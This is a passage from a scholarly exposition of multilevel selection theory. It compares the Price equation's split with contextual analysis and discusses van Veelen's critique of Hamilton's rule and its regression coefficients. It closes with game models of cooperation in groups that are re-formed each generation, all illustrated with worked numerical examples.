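An individual's own trait is part of Z, which matters in small groups. If one member's trait changes while Z stays fixed, its neighbours' average trait must change in the opposite direction. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, argues that this biases the estimate of the individual effect. The neighbour approach instead replaces Z with the average of the other members. In the two groups of a hundred, this changes the individual slope only slightly, from −0.20 (the gross cost) to −0.19 (the net cost). In groups of two with the same fitness rule, w = 1 + Z − 0.2z, an individual that started to cooperate would raise Z by 0.5 and gain 0.3 overall. Its behaviour would therefore not be altruistic, but contextual analysis would still give an individual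 slope of −0.2.

### Where the two methods give opposite verdicts

The clearest problem for the Price split is a trait that affects only its owner. Gardner's *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection* uses the example of eyesight. Suppose that sharp eyesight adds 0.2 to its owner's fitness and nobody else's, and that by chance one group of 100 has 80 sharp-eyed members and another has 20. The first group averages 1.16 offspring per member and the second 1.04, so the between-group part is positive. But a sharp-eyed individual has a fitness of 1.2 in either group, so the group effect is zero.

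Okasha calls such a correlation a cross-level by-product. George Williams made the same point in 1966, using the example of a herd of deer that does well only because each deer runs fast.

Soft selection creates the opposite problem. Every group has the same output, usually because its members share a fixed amount of food or space, and the trait affects only how they divide it. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, had already used covariances to relate this case to other models of selection in groups. Let w = 1 + 0.2(z − Z), so that a strong competitor gains at the expense of the rest of its group. Both groups then average one offspring per member, so the between-group part is zero. But a strong competitor has 1.04 offspring in the group with 80 strong competitors and 1.16 in the group with 20. Because its fitness depends on its neighbours,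 contextual analysis gives a group effect of −0.2.

| Fitness rule | Price: between | Price: within | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism: 1 + Z − 0.2z | +0.072 | −0.032 | +0.090 | −0.050 | +0.040 |
| Eyesight: 1 + 0.2z | +0.018 | +0.032 | 0 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Soft selection: 1 + 0.2(z − Z) | 0 | +0.032 | −0.018 | +0.050 | +0.032 |

Both methods give the same total change, so a biologist who only wants to predict the next generation can use either. The choice matters when estimating how much of the change is due to groups.

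In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha compared the Price split with two other ways of dividing the total and found none of the three wholly satisfactory. The Price split allows group selection on a trait that affects only its owner, and the other two allow it when groups do not differ in fitness. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), he preferred contextual analysis in general but made an exception for soft selection, where he thought the Price split did better. In *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (2016), Bourrat accepted the general preference but argued that the exception is a mistake.

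One way to fix the Price split is to apply it only to groups whose members affect one another's fitness, as Sober and Wilson do. This rules out the eyesight example. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out a drawback that also troubled Okasha. If each sharp-eyed individual helped its neighbours even slightly, the groups would qualify, and the whole between-group part would count as group selection. With a group effect of 0.001, the between-group part would be 0.0181, of which only 0.0001 would come from the help.

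### The same numbers from different causes

Another of Okasha's examples treats genes as the individuals and organisms as the groups. An organism carries two copies of a gene, each of type A or type B. Organisms with two As produce 4 gametes (eggs or sperm), those with one of each produce 3, and those with two Bs produce 2. Normally half of a mixed organism's gametes would carry A, but here 2 of the 3 do, a bias known as meiotic drive.

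Selection seems to act at both levels here, since organisms with more As produce more gametes and A also outcompetes B inside mixed organisms. However, each A leaves 2 copies and each B leaves 1, whatever the partner. Contextual analysis therefore gives no group effect, because the advantage of belonging to a fitter organism exactly cancels the disadvantage of sharing it with a cheat. The Price split correctly gives a positive part at both levels.

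We would get the same numbers from a trait that affected only its owner. If A left two copies and B one, with no interaction between them, contextual analysis would correctly yield no group effect. No calculation that uses only traits, groups and fitnesses can give the right answer in both cases, because its inputs are the same in both. This is a stronger reason than a few awkward examples to doubt that either method is always correct.

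### Two meanings of group selection

Some of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. In contextual analysis, it means that an individual's fitness depends on the kind of group it belongs to. In the Price split, it means that differences in average fitness between groups are associated with the trait. Charles Goodnight, a biologist who has done much to promote contextual analysis, defends the first meaning. He and two colleagues argued in 1992 that soft selection does involve group selection, because an individual's success depends on its group's trait.

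In 2015 Goodnight added an explanation of why this selection leaves no difference in fitness between groups. Selection on individuals would make the group with more strong competitors fitter, he argued, but group selection exactly cancels that advantage. In the example, the two slopes are indeed +0.2 and −0.2. Krupp replies that these slopes do not show two processes at work. If the groups have equal output because they have equal amounts of food, competition over the food is enough to explain everything. Two opposing forces could happen to balance in some real cases, but the regression would look the same.

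Gardner prefers the Price split because it defines selection on groups in the same way as selection on individuals, as a covariance between trait and fitness. He considers contextual analysis useful for measuring something different, the selection that adapts individuals to the groups they live in.

Gardner does not see the eyesight example as a problem for the Price split. He argues that the split was never meant to distinguish social traits from non-social ones, which biologists can do with the costs and benefits in kin selection theory. He also thinks that good eyesight results from selection between groups as well as within them. In his view, the split is meant to show whether selection can produce adaptations for the good of the group. These can evolve if the members of each group are identical clones, because all selection is then between groups, whereas selection within groups tends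 to undermine such adaptations.

This defence works for the question Gardner is asking. But it means that a positive between-group part does not show that individuals in a group affect one another, so anyone who cites it as evidence for cooperation needs to establish those effects separately.

### Begging chicks and a missing cat

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that each method assumes a different cause of success inside the group. They divide an individual's fitness into a component that comes from its own interaction with the environment and a component that comes from the group's. In contextual analysis, the individual component depends only on the individual's own trait. In the Price split, it depends on how the individual compares with the rest of its group:

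| | Individual component | Group component |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | β₁z | β₂Z |
| Price split | β₁(z − Z) | (β₁ + β₂)Z |

Both rows add up to β₁z + β₂Z, so fitness data alone cannot show which is right. In *Causal models of multilevel selection*, Thies (2022) distinguishes the two by whom individuals compete against, which is only members of their own group in the Price split but the whole population in contextual analysis.

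Thies and Watson (2019), in a draft of *Identifying causes of social evolution*, illustrate this with chicks begging for worms. A chick that begs loudly gets more worms, but the noise may lead a cat to the nest, which endangers all the chicks in it. Contextual analysis assumes that each chick receives worms according to its own volume alone, so a loud nest gets more in total (6 worms in the draft's illustration, compared with 3 for a quiet nest). The Price split assumes that the chicks in a nest compete for a fixed supply, so both nests get 3 worms and begging only changes which chicks eat them.

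Suppose we measured the chicks' fitness and found w = 2 + 0.3z − 0.5Z, where z is 1 for a loud chick and 0 for a quiet one. If a chick's food depends only on its own begging, the cat accounts for all of the −0.5Z. If the chicks compete for a fixed supply, the food component is 0.3(z − Z), and the cat accounts for only −0.2Z. Our estimate of the danger of a noisy nest therefore depends on how the parents distribute food.

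To decide between the assumptions of contextual analysis and those of the Price split, we would have to keep the cat away. Under contextual analysis, a chick's fitness would then be 2 + 0.3z, regardless of how loudly its nestmates begged. Under the Price split, it would be 2 + 0.3(z − Z), because loud nestmates would still leave a chick with less food.

Thies and Watson present the two sets of assumptions as causal graphs, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. Both graphs have an arrow from the group's trait to the group component of fitness. The graph for the Price split also has an arrow from the group's trait to the individual component, which represents competition within the group. An experiment can show whether this additional effect exists by removing the effect that both graphs share and leaving the additional one intact.

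The published article applies this to water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more, but females leave patches where the males are too aggressive, which leaves fewer females for all the males there. The corresponding experiment is to stop females from leaving and see whether a male's success still depends on how aggressive the other males in his patch are.

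Thies and Watson acknowledge that such an experiment may not be feasible. It may also show that neither method is right, for instance if parents bring a loud nest some additional food but not enough to match the additional begging. The experiment also requires deciding in advance that predation acts on the group and feeding on the individual. Krupp's rule for deciding this, which builds on work Okasha published in 2016, is that selection acts on groups when the trait affects the survival or reproduction of the group as a unit, so that all its members share the effect equally. The crew of a ship that may sink are in this position, as are the chicks if a cat that finds the nest eats all of them.

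### When a split explains something

The Price split is true by arithmetic, whatever the biology, so one can reasonably ask how it could explain anything. Clarke (2015), in *Multi-Level Selection and the Explanatory Value of Mathematical Decompositions*, addresses this with the example of a hotel that needs 500 guests to avoid bankruptcy. Last winter it had 900 skiers and 100 other guests. This winter there is little snow, and it has 200 skiers and 100 others. The guests can be divided into skiers and non-skiers, or into blond guests whose names begin with K and everyone else. Both divisions give the correct total, but only the first helps explain the bankruptcy.

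Clarke identifies three conditions that make the first division useful. A change in the snow affects the number of skiers without affecting the number of other guests. People are interested in what would have happened with more snow. They also know how the total number of guests determines whether the hotel survives. A mathematical split that meets all three conditions can help explain an outcome even though it contains no facts of its own.

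The first condition is the hard one for the Price split to meet, because the split's two parts do not change independently. In the two groups of a hundred, cooperators are less fit than the defectors in their group because cooperating lowers their fitness by 0.2. Removing that loss would eliminate the fitness differences within groups, but it would also make the more cooperative group fitter and raise the between-group part from 0.072 to 0.090. Contextual analysis, which Clarke leaves aside, does better on this condition because its group part is 0.090 with or without the loss.

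Clarke considers five ways of suppressing variation within or between groups, such as giving members more power to retaliate. He concludes that the Price split is explanatory mainly when the resources that a group shares out are "subtractable", the economists' term for resources that one person's use makes unavailable to others. If members are dividing a fixed amount of food, giving them equal shares removes the differences between them without changing the group's total. This is also the situation in which Thies and Watson find, by different reasoning, that the Price split matches the causes.

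### Comparing group members with solitary individuals

Both methods have trouble when all the members of a group are alike, as in many simple multicellular organisms. A colony of *Volvox* or one of its relatives often grows from a single cell, so its cells are genetically almost identical. An individual's trait then equals its group's average, so the regression cannot estimate separate slopes for the two. In the Price split, all selection is between groups, even if the cells only stick together and have no effect on one another.

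Shelton and Michod get around this by asking how well a cell would do on its own, which they call its counterfactual fitness. In their model, a cell that invests more in growth divides faster but is more likely to die, so a solitary cell does best with an intermediate investment. Living in a larger colony protects cells from death, which can change the best investment. Shelton and Michod treat selection for traits that would help a solitary cell as individual selection, and attribute the rest to the group. They assume that only selection on groups can make cells worse at living alone.

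The approach distinguishes three kinds of selection that can operate together: selection specific to groups, selection among the members of a group, and selection for traits that would be useful to an individual anywhere. The Price split combines the first kind with part of the third. The approach can also track the origin of a new kind of organism. At first, cells do about as well alone as in a colony. As they come to depend on one another, their fitness inside the group can remain high while their counterfactual fitness falls to zero.

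We can apply the same comparison to the two groups of a hundred. If a solitary cooperator lost fitness by cooperating and benefited nobody, its fitness would be 0.8, and a solitary defector's would be 1. The individual part is then −0.050 and the group part +0.090, as in contextual analysis. But the counterfactual version would still work if the groups were uniform, provided a biologist could measure how individuals fare alone.

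*Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) questions more generally whether selection at one level can vary independently of selection at another, as biologists often suggest when they say that the two oppose each other. Okasha thinks it can, because a group's fitness may depend on what its members do without depending on their fitness. Bourrat denies this for groups of limited size, using the same argument about long-term fitness that he made against separating MLS1 from MLS2. He therefore looks for a weaker kind of independence, in which one can change the strength of selection on individuals without automatically changing the strength of selection on groups.

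He tests each method on a population of two pairs, with trait values of 1 and 2 in one pair and 2 and 3 in the other. For contextual analysis, he sets each individual's fitness to z + Z. When fitness is measured relative to the population average, both slopes are 0.25. He then changes the 2 in the second pair to a 1 without changing anyone's number of offspring. The individual slope falls to 0.15, but the group slope also changes, to 0.85. The Price split and the neighbour approach fail in the same way.

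The test seems too strict. It alters an individual's trait without letting its fitness respond, so the individual no longer obeys the rule z + Z, and both estimates unsurprisingly move. We could instead change the rule by lowering the cost of cooperation in the two groups of a hundred from 0.2 to 0.1. In contextual analysis, the individual slope would then go from −0.2 to −0.1 and the group slope would stay at 1, at least if we measured absolute fitness. In the Price split, the between-group slope would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, so only contextual analysis passes this version of the test.

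Bourrat's own solution is to divide the trait. He measures it in an individual removed from its group, and attributes to the group any difference between that value and the individual's value inside the group. Woodlice, for example, lose less water when they huddle together. A woodlouse's resistance to drying out when alone would be the individual part, and the improvement from huddling would be the group part. This division passes his test, but a similar division of fitness, close to the one Shelton and Michod use, does not.

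It is less helpful for the evolution of cooperation. If cooperators cooperate to the same extent wherever they are, living in a group makes no difference to the trait, and the group part is zero. All the change in the two groups of a hundred would then count as selection on individuals, even though cooperation spreads there only because cooperators tend to have cooperative neighbours.

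## What the Price equation can and cannot explain

The Price split and contextual analysis both divide the covariance between fitness and trait between levels of selection. The covariance gives the correct total effect of selection in every population, even where the two methods divide it differently. Critics of the Price equation object that an equation compatible with every outcome cannot explain why one outcome happened and not another. They also object that its regression slopes often measure no real effect.

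### An equation that fits every outcome

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has raised these objections since 2005. In 2012 he and three colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is true but doesn't help a team win. The Price equation needs only the trait values of two populations and a record of which members of the second descend from which members of the first. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that even this record can be arbitrary. The equation therefore rules nothing out, and predicting evolution requires more information, such as a rule that gives each individual's fitness.

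Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the Price equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" in a popular book. Frank replies that he had also called it a mathematical tautology and meant no criticism. Analysis of variance also rewrites a total as a sum of parts without adding information, and statisticians still find it useful. Price intended the equation mainly for deriving general relations, not for numerical calculation.

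Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers the football joke by pointing out that a child learning the game does need to be told that the aim is to score more goals than the other team. In Gardner's view, the equation likewise defines selection rather than predicting it. A model with particular assumptions can provide an example of selection but cannot define it for cases outside those assumptions. The covariance that defines selection does not include competition for limited resources, which many biologists have considered part of natural selection. Lineages that grow without limit are therefore still under selection if they grow at different rates.

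Luck can also make a trait covary with fitness, so Gardner lets w stand for expected fitness when he wants to exclude chance. This works, but expected fitness depends on what else could have happened, which a biologist has to work out from a model of the population.

### A straight line through a curve

Price wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance, but the slope is not necessarily the effect of the trait on fitness. Van Veelen shows this with simulated data in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* (2025). He starts with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values z, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each parent's number of offspring is random, with an average of 1 + z². The true effect of z² is therefore 1 and the linear effect of z is 0, but the linear version of the Price equation gives a slope of 0.984.

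Average fitness rises from 1 to 2 as the trait z goes from 0 to 1, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope close to 1, about 0.984. Multiplying that slope by the variance of the trait, 0.1, gives the correct covariance between fitness and the trait, 0.0984. If we fit a curve with terms for both z and z², the coefficients are 0.040 and 0.944. Among these parents the covariance of z² with z is also 0.1, so the curve gives (0.040 + 0.944) × 0.1 = 0.0984 as well. Both fits give the exact covariance, but only the curve comes close to the rule that produced the data.

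The straight line's slope also depends on which parents are in the population. With evenly spaced trait values, it is on average twice the mean trait. Under the same fitness rule, the slope would be about 0.5 if the parents' trait values ranged from 0 to 0.5, and about 1.5 if they ranged from 0.5 to 1. Treating 0.984 as a fixed effect would therefore be badly wrong for either population.

Gardner replies to such objections that the equation does not assume a straight-line relationship. The line's slope multiplied by the variance gives the correct amount of selection however poorly the line fits, and he takes this to show that natural selection responds only to additive effects. Van Veelen agrees that the total is always correct. But he objects, as he also did in *The problem with the price equation* (2020), that the equation is so general that its terms have no meaning unless fitness really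 has the assumed form. The simulation supports him on this point, because the slope of 0.984 correctly summarizes one generation but is not the linear effect of the trait.

### A different rule for each model

Van Veelen's remedy is what he calls the Generalized Price equation. One starts by choosing a formula for fitness that contains at least a constant and a term for the individual's own trait. One then finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, and replaces each individual's actual fitness w with the value ŵ that the formula gives. Fitting by least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with every term in the formula, so Cov(ŵ, z) equals Cov(w, z) and

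w̄Δz̄ = Cov(ŵ, z) + E(wΔz).

Each choice of formula turns this into a different equation, and every one of them is exact. For a social trait in pairs, let y be the partner's trait and assume faithful inheritance. Three of the possible formulas give these rules:

| Formula for fitness | The trait increases when |
|---|---|
| a + βz | β > 0 |
| a − cz + by | rb > c |
| a − cz + by + dzy | rb + r₂d > c |

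Here r is Cov(z, y)/Var(z), and r₂ is Cov(z, zy)/Var(z). The middle rule is Hamilton's. David Queller published the last one in 1985, and it adds an effect d that occurs only when both partners have the trait. Setting d to zero gives Hamilton's rule, and setting b to zero as well gives the rule for a trait that affects only its owner.

All three rules give the right direction of change in any population, whichever formula is true. Yet no one uses the first rule, which leaves out social effects, to explain altruism, because its single coefficient combines what altruists lose by helping with what they gain from having altruistic partners. Van Veelen argues that the same reasoning applies to Hamilton's rule when the effects of two partners interact. If being correct were enough, we would have no reason to prefer Hamilton's rule to the non-social one. He recommends the formula whose coefficients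 stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. In a theoretical model the author already knows which formula that is, and with real data statistical tests can help to find it.

If biologists define b and c as regression coefficients, Hamilton's rule cannot fail, so there is no point in testing it in the field. Van Veelen says that all twelve explicit tests in a 2014 review by Andrew Bourke rested on the mistaken belief that the rule could fail. He thinks biologists should instead measure how fitness depends on the traits of both partners.

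The journal *eLife* called the paper a landmark contribution and published the reviewers' criticisms with it. One reviewer pointed out that the covariance equation above is no more general than Price's own, since it applies to exactly the same cases. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name, because the regression version does allow more formulas than Price's. The reviewer also said that many users treat the equation's slopes as descriptive statistics for one population and do not mean to infer a "true model" behind them. Van Veelen answered that descriptive statistics are only preparation for serious empirical work. The reviewer's proposed compromise seems right: the slopes describe the population at hand without further assumptions, but using them to predict or assign causes requires a model that the data justify.

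Another reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no improvement. This objection misses the argument, since van Veelen repeatedly says the rule is exact. The same reviewer noted that Smith and colleagues had extended the rule in a similar way in 2010, using data on bacteria. Van Veelen shares their aim but doubts their result, because most of the curvature they found disappears when growth is measured on a logarithmic scale.

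A sympathetic reviewer raises the more practical worry that the extra coefficients will be hard to estimate in nature. Most field studies do not even estimate b and c, and only check whether cooperation is more common among closer relatives. Van Veelen accepts that his argument may not affect such comparisons much.

### Missing information and wrong formulas

Critics often say that the Price equation is dynamically insufficient. A model is dynamically sufficient if its current variables are enough to compute its state in every later generation. The Price equation gives the change over one generation, but computing the next change requires a new covariance, which the equation does not supply.

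In the example with two groups of a hundred, the fitness rule w = 1 + Z − 0.2z stays the same, and 52.9% of the population are cooperators after one generation. If the groups stay separate, cooperators rise to 55.7% in the next generation. If everyone mixes and forms new groups of 100 at random, cooperators fall to 49.5%. The coefficients 1 and −0.2 are correct in both cases, but predicting the second generation also requires a rule for how individuals form groups.

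How much we have to add to the Price equation depends on the population. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that the average trait is enough when there are only two types, because it fixes the share of each. With more types, or with a continuous trait such as height, we need another assumption, for example that the trait is normally distributed. Groups create a similar problem even with two types, because the same overall share of cooperators can be spread among groups in many ways.

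Frank considers dynamic insufficiency a poor objection to the Price equation, because classical genetic models can follow a population through time only by assuming more at the start. Given the same assumptions, the Price equation can also follow a population through time. This is a good answer to the charge that the equation is defective, but it also means that the predictions come from the extra assumptions rather than the equation.

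Misspecification is a different problem. The formula for fitness is wrong, so its coefficients change with the make-up of the population, as with the straight line through the curve. Van Veelen complains that biologists often blame changing coefficients on dynamic insufficiency. He is right to separate misspecification from dynamic insufficiency, because either can occur without the other. In the example of the two groups of a hundred, the fitness formula is right but information about the next generation is missing. Misspecification occurs alone when we know everything about how a population develops but describe it with the wrong formula.

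### A task that takes two

Suppose that two animals can catch a large prey only if both of them hunt. Hunting costs 0.2 whether or not it succeeds, and a successful hunt adds 0.5 to the fitness of each. This is a very small threshold public good, in which cooperation pays only if enough others cooperate. Fitness is

w = 1 − 0.2z + 0.5zy,

where z and y are 1 for animals that hunt and 0 for animals that do not. Let a quarter of the animals be paired with their own type for certain and the rest at random, so that r = 0.25. If x is the share of hunters in the population, the chance that a hunter's partner also hunts is 0.25 + 0.75x. A hunter's average fitness is therefore 0.8 + 0.5(0.25 + 0.75x), while an animal that does not hunt always has a fitness of 1. Hunting spreads if x is above 20% and declines if x is below it.

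We can describe this population with Hamilton's rule, using the regression formula that has no term for joint hunting. *Queller's 'Separation Condition' Explained and Defended* (Birch and Marshall, 2014) gives general expressions for the two coefficients, which here reduce to b = 0.5(0.25 + 0.75x)/1.25 and c = 0.2 − b. The table compares these coefficients with the between-group and within-group parts of the Price equation, where each pair is a group and both parts are divided by the variance of the trait.

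| Share of hunters | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression cost c | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Regression benefit b | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| rb − c | −0.0375 | 0 | +0.1125 | +0.2625 |
| Between-group part | +0.0375 | +0.0750 | +0.1875 | +0.3375 |
| Within-group part | −0.0750 | −0.0750 | −0.0750 | −0.0750 |
| Sum of the two parts | −0.0375 | 0 | +0.1125 | +0.2625 |

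Hamilton's rule and the Price split both get the direction right in every column. But in Hamilton's rule, the "cost" of hunting falls as hunters become more common and then turns into a gain, although every hunter loses 0.2 fitness throughout. The Price split does a little better because its within-group part reflects that a hunter always has 0.2 less fitness than a partner that stays behind. All of the change appears in the between-group part.

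The regression cost also does not measure how the benefit of hunting depends on how common hunters are, so this dependence cannot justify the changing cost. When 10% of the animals hunt, a randomly chosen animal has a 10% chance of having a hunting partner. If it started to hunt and its partner's behaviour stayed the same, it would lose 0.2 and gain 0.05 on average, a net loss of 0.15, whereas the regression cost is only 0.07.

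Fixed values of b and c would not work because, with r constant, rb − c would have the same sign at every share of hunters, but the direction of change reverses at 20%. With the actual cost of 0.2 and reward of 0.5, for example, rb would be 0.125, and the rule would wrongly predict that hunting always declines. Queller's rule avoids this problem. Since b is zero, it becomes 0.5r₂ > 0.2, where r₂ is the chance that a hunter's partner also hunts. Only r₂ changes with the share of hunters, while the fitness effects stay at 0.5 and 0.2.

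This population is dynamically sufficient as long as pairs keep forming in the same way, meaning that we can calculate every later generation from the starting share of hunters. Hunters take over if they start at 50% and disappear if they start at 10%. The costs and benefits change only because we left out the joint effect.

### When behaviour does not reveal the genes

In the example so far, animals with the gene for hunting always hunt. Biologists in the field mostly observe behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to genes. They therefore want to separate how a behaviour affects fitness from how strongly genes affect the behaviour. In 1992 Queller stated that this works only if the part of fitness that a regression on behaviour leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the genes. He concluded that kin selection and group selection methods both fail to meet this condition when relatives interact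 and the effects of their behaviour do not add up.

Van Veelen and his colleagues claimed in 2012 to have a counterexample showing that the two methods are not equally general. In their game, an animal with a gene for cooperation cooperates only with a certain probability. Birch and Marshall found that van Veelen's group had tested Queller's condition on a regression that included only the animal's own behaviour. When the partner's behaviour is also included, the condition holds only if the effects are additive, the partners are unrelated, or the gene always or never produces the behaviour. A regression that compares groups has the same problem.

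The failure can make the methods predict change in the wrong direction. Suppose that 70% of the animals in the hunting example carry the gene and that each carrier hunts half the time. Both methods then predict that the gene will rise to 70.3%, but it falls to 69.9%. They make the same error because they fit the same straight-line relationship, one using the behaviour of the two partners and the other using the pair's average and each animal's difference from it.

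Birch and Marshall successfully defend Queller, but they conclude that both methods need extra terms when effects are not additive. This is close to what van Veelen proposed a decade later. Queller's condition is weaker than van Veelen's test. The animals in the table satisfy Queller's condition because their genes fully determine whether they hunt, but their regression costs and benefits still change.

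### Choosing what to hold fixed

Even with the right formula, dividing a change into parts does not by itself identify causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the Price equation to the rule for the change in a product:

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb,

where x′ is the new value of x. One term changes x while holding b at its old value, and the other changes b while holding x at its new value. In the Price equation, the two things that change are how common each type is and what trait its offspring have. Economists use the same algebra to divide a wage gap into a part due to differences in education and a part due to differences in pay for the same education. They often care most about the second part, because it may indicate discrimination.

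Frank stresses that the division is purely descriptive. It becomes causal only when someone decides what to hold fixed and asks what would have happened in that case. He expects people to keep disagreeing about whether isolating one force in this way is useful or misleading.

The choice affects the numbers even for the basic split between selection and transmission. In his 2012 article Frank also gives a version that holds the offspring's traits fixed in the selection term:

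w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + w̄E(Δz).

In the example with two groups of a hundred, where 1% of the cooperators' offspring were defectors, Price's version gives 0.0400 for selection and −0.0074 for transmission. The alternative gives 0.0396 and −0.0070, with the same total. Okasha prefers the alternative because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term, while Frank uses whichever suits the problem. For example, if only very sick animals would have had altered offspring, but they have no offspring, the alternative includes a change in transmission that never happens. Price's covariance is therefore a sensible definition of selection, but the algebra is also consistent with others.

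Frank's best evidence for the Price equation is his experience of using it. In *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), he recalls working out the sex ratios of fig wasps with extremely complicated genetic models, whose results always had a simple interpretation in terms of kinship. He later got the same answers from the Price equation, with less work and for a wider range of cases. He accepts that other methods are often better for calculating complex dynamics. Van Veelen replies that where the equation does no harm, one can usually remove it without affecting the result. They can both be right, because the equation can save work even when the same result can be reached without it.

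### Are kin selection and group selection the same process?

According to Gardner, the Price equation showed that the decades-long debate between kin selection and group selection was largely over nothing. Hamilton's rule and the Price split divide the same covariance, so they must give the same total, as they do in every column of the hunting table.

The totals are equivalent, but people dispute whether the parts have a fixed meaning, and much of the argument over Hamilton's rule is about this question. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published an article in *Nature* on the evolution of insect societies, from which van Veelen takes the claim that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Abbot and many colleagues replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness, the accounting method behind the rule, is as general as the theory of natural selection itself. The hunting example shows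 how both sides could be partly right. Hamilton's rule fails if costs and benefits are fixed numbers that describe what the behaviour does, but it always holds if they are regression coefficients calculated afresh for each population.

In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen describes the second practice as reverse engineering the costs and benefits to make the rule true. He also distinguishes the process of kin selection from Hamilton's rule, a formula that may or may not describe it well. If the hunters in the table are paired with their own type because they are relatives, hunting spreads by kin selection, but no fixed costs and benefits make Hamilton's rule work. People who share a norm may also seek one another out without being related, and if the effects of their behaviour are additive, Hamilton's rule works perfectly even though no kin selection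 is involved.

This last distinction depends partly on how broadly one uses the word "kin". In a 1975 passage that Frank reprints, Hamilton preferred to speak of group selection wherever there were clearly groups, and to add "kin" or "low migration" to explain why their members were alike. Frank also sees the two approaches as different ways of assigning causes, and thinks they usually give roughly the same predictions about how traits evolve.

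We therefore cannot tell from an observed change in a trait's frequency whether kin selection or group selection was responsible, because the two accounts are different ways of dividing up the same change. Evidence can settle narrower questions, such as why cooperators end up together and whether the benefit of cooperating depends on how many others do so. Van Veelen similarly argues that research on human culture can find out whether competition between groups has shaped human behaviour only if we know how people learn from each other, how alike the members of a group are and how norms affect their behaviour. He thinks inclusive fitness has little to add to any of these questions.

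## Game models in which groups are re-formed every generation

To predict more than one generation with the Price equation, we need a rule for how individuals form groups. In the simplest game models, this rule is part of a life cycle that repeats every generation. Individuals gather in groups of n, play a game and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The groups then dissolve, and the offspring mix across the whole population before forming new groups. If the make-up of the new groups depends only on the overall share of cooperators, p, then the current value of p is enough to compute its value in every later generation.

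### Trait-groups

David Sloan Wilson described this life cycle in a 1975 article, which he reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976). Most plants and animals travel widely at only one stage of life. A caterpillar, for example, stays on one or a few plants, but the butterfly ranges over whole fields. Feeding, competition and predation therefore mostly take place within what Wilson called trait-groups, which are much smaller than the population that interbreeds.

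Suppose that a trait changes its carrier's fitness by f_d and the fitness of every other member of the group by f_r. Wilson averaged the fitness of carriers and non-carriers over all the groups. In terms of F, his condition for the trait to spread is

f_d > (1 − nF)f_r.

When all groups have the same composition, F is 0 and the trait spreads only if carriers gain more from it than their neighbours do. When carriers and non-carriers live in separate groups, F is 1 and the trait spreads if it raises the group's total fitness. Wilson saw real populations as lying on a continuum between these extremes. Random grouping gives F = 1/n, and the condition becomes f_d > 0. A trait that raises its carrier's fitness then spreads even if it helps the neighbours more, but one that lowers its carrier's fitness declines.

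Wilson also described insects whose females settle at random and lay e eggs each, after which the larvae mingle. A trait of the larvae is favoured if f_d > −(e − 1)f_r. With ten eggs per female, the trait can spread even if a larva loses almost nine times what each neighbour gains, and larvae need not recognise their siblings. Wilson first presented this as lying outside the traditional concept of kin selection, but in the conclusions of the thesis he wrote that kin selection could also explain every trait that his model could.

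### A public good in random groups

In a linear public goods game, each cooperator pays c to produce a benefit b, which all n members of its group share equally. In a group with k cooperators, a defector gets kb/n and a cooperator gets kb/n − c, so defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group.

To compare the two types across the whole population, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, separate what individuals receive from their own behaviour from what they receive from others. A cooperator's own behaviour brings it b/n − c, and a defector's brings it nothing. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's n − 1 group-mates, and e_D the same number for a defector. Cooperation spreads when

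(e_C − e_D)b/n + b/n − c > 0.

In random groups, both types have p(n − 1) cooperating group-mates on average, so the first term is zero and the condition is b/n > c. Cooperating changes an individual's own payoff by b/n − c, so no behaviour that lowers the individual's own payoff can spread. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, cooperation spreads in groups of four, stays at the same frequency in groups of five and declines in larger groups.

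Wilson called cooperation "weak altruism" when b/n exceeds c and "strong altruism" when it does not. Only the strong form lowers the actor's fitness. Fletcher and Doebeli object that this distinction determines the outcome only when groups form at random. If every group contained exactly one cooperator, e_C would be 0 and e_D would be 1, and cooperators would do worse than defectors by c no matter how large b/n was.

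The result for random groups also depends on how individuals reproduce. In *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, Fontanari and Santos (2024) study random groups in which the benefit goes only to others and each offspring needs two different parents from the same group. In a group of two, both members are parents of every offspring, so a defector cannot outbreed its partner. Selection then acts only through the higher output of groups with cooperators, and cooperation spreads whenever b exceeds c. For groups in general, they find that cooperation is the only stable outcome if the cost is small and the benefit large. If reproduction is asexual or an individual can mate with itself, cooperation disappears, which is the usual result for random groups.

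### Adding assortment

Now suppose that each group-mate is of an individual's own type with probability r and otherwise comes at random from the population. A cooperator then has (n − 1)[r + (1 − r)p] cooperating group-mates on average and a defector has (n − 1)(1 − r)p. The difference is (n − 1)r, and the condition for cooperation to spread becomes

b[r + (1 − r)/n] > c.

The expression in brackets is F, so this is the rule bF > c derived from the Price equation. In very large groups it becomes rb > c, and with complete assortment it becomes b > c.

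If reproduction rates equal payoffs, the replicator equation for the whole population is dp/dt = p(1 − p)(bF − c). We can write it as

dp/dt = (b − c)F p(1 − p) − c(1 − F)p(1 − p).

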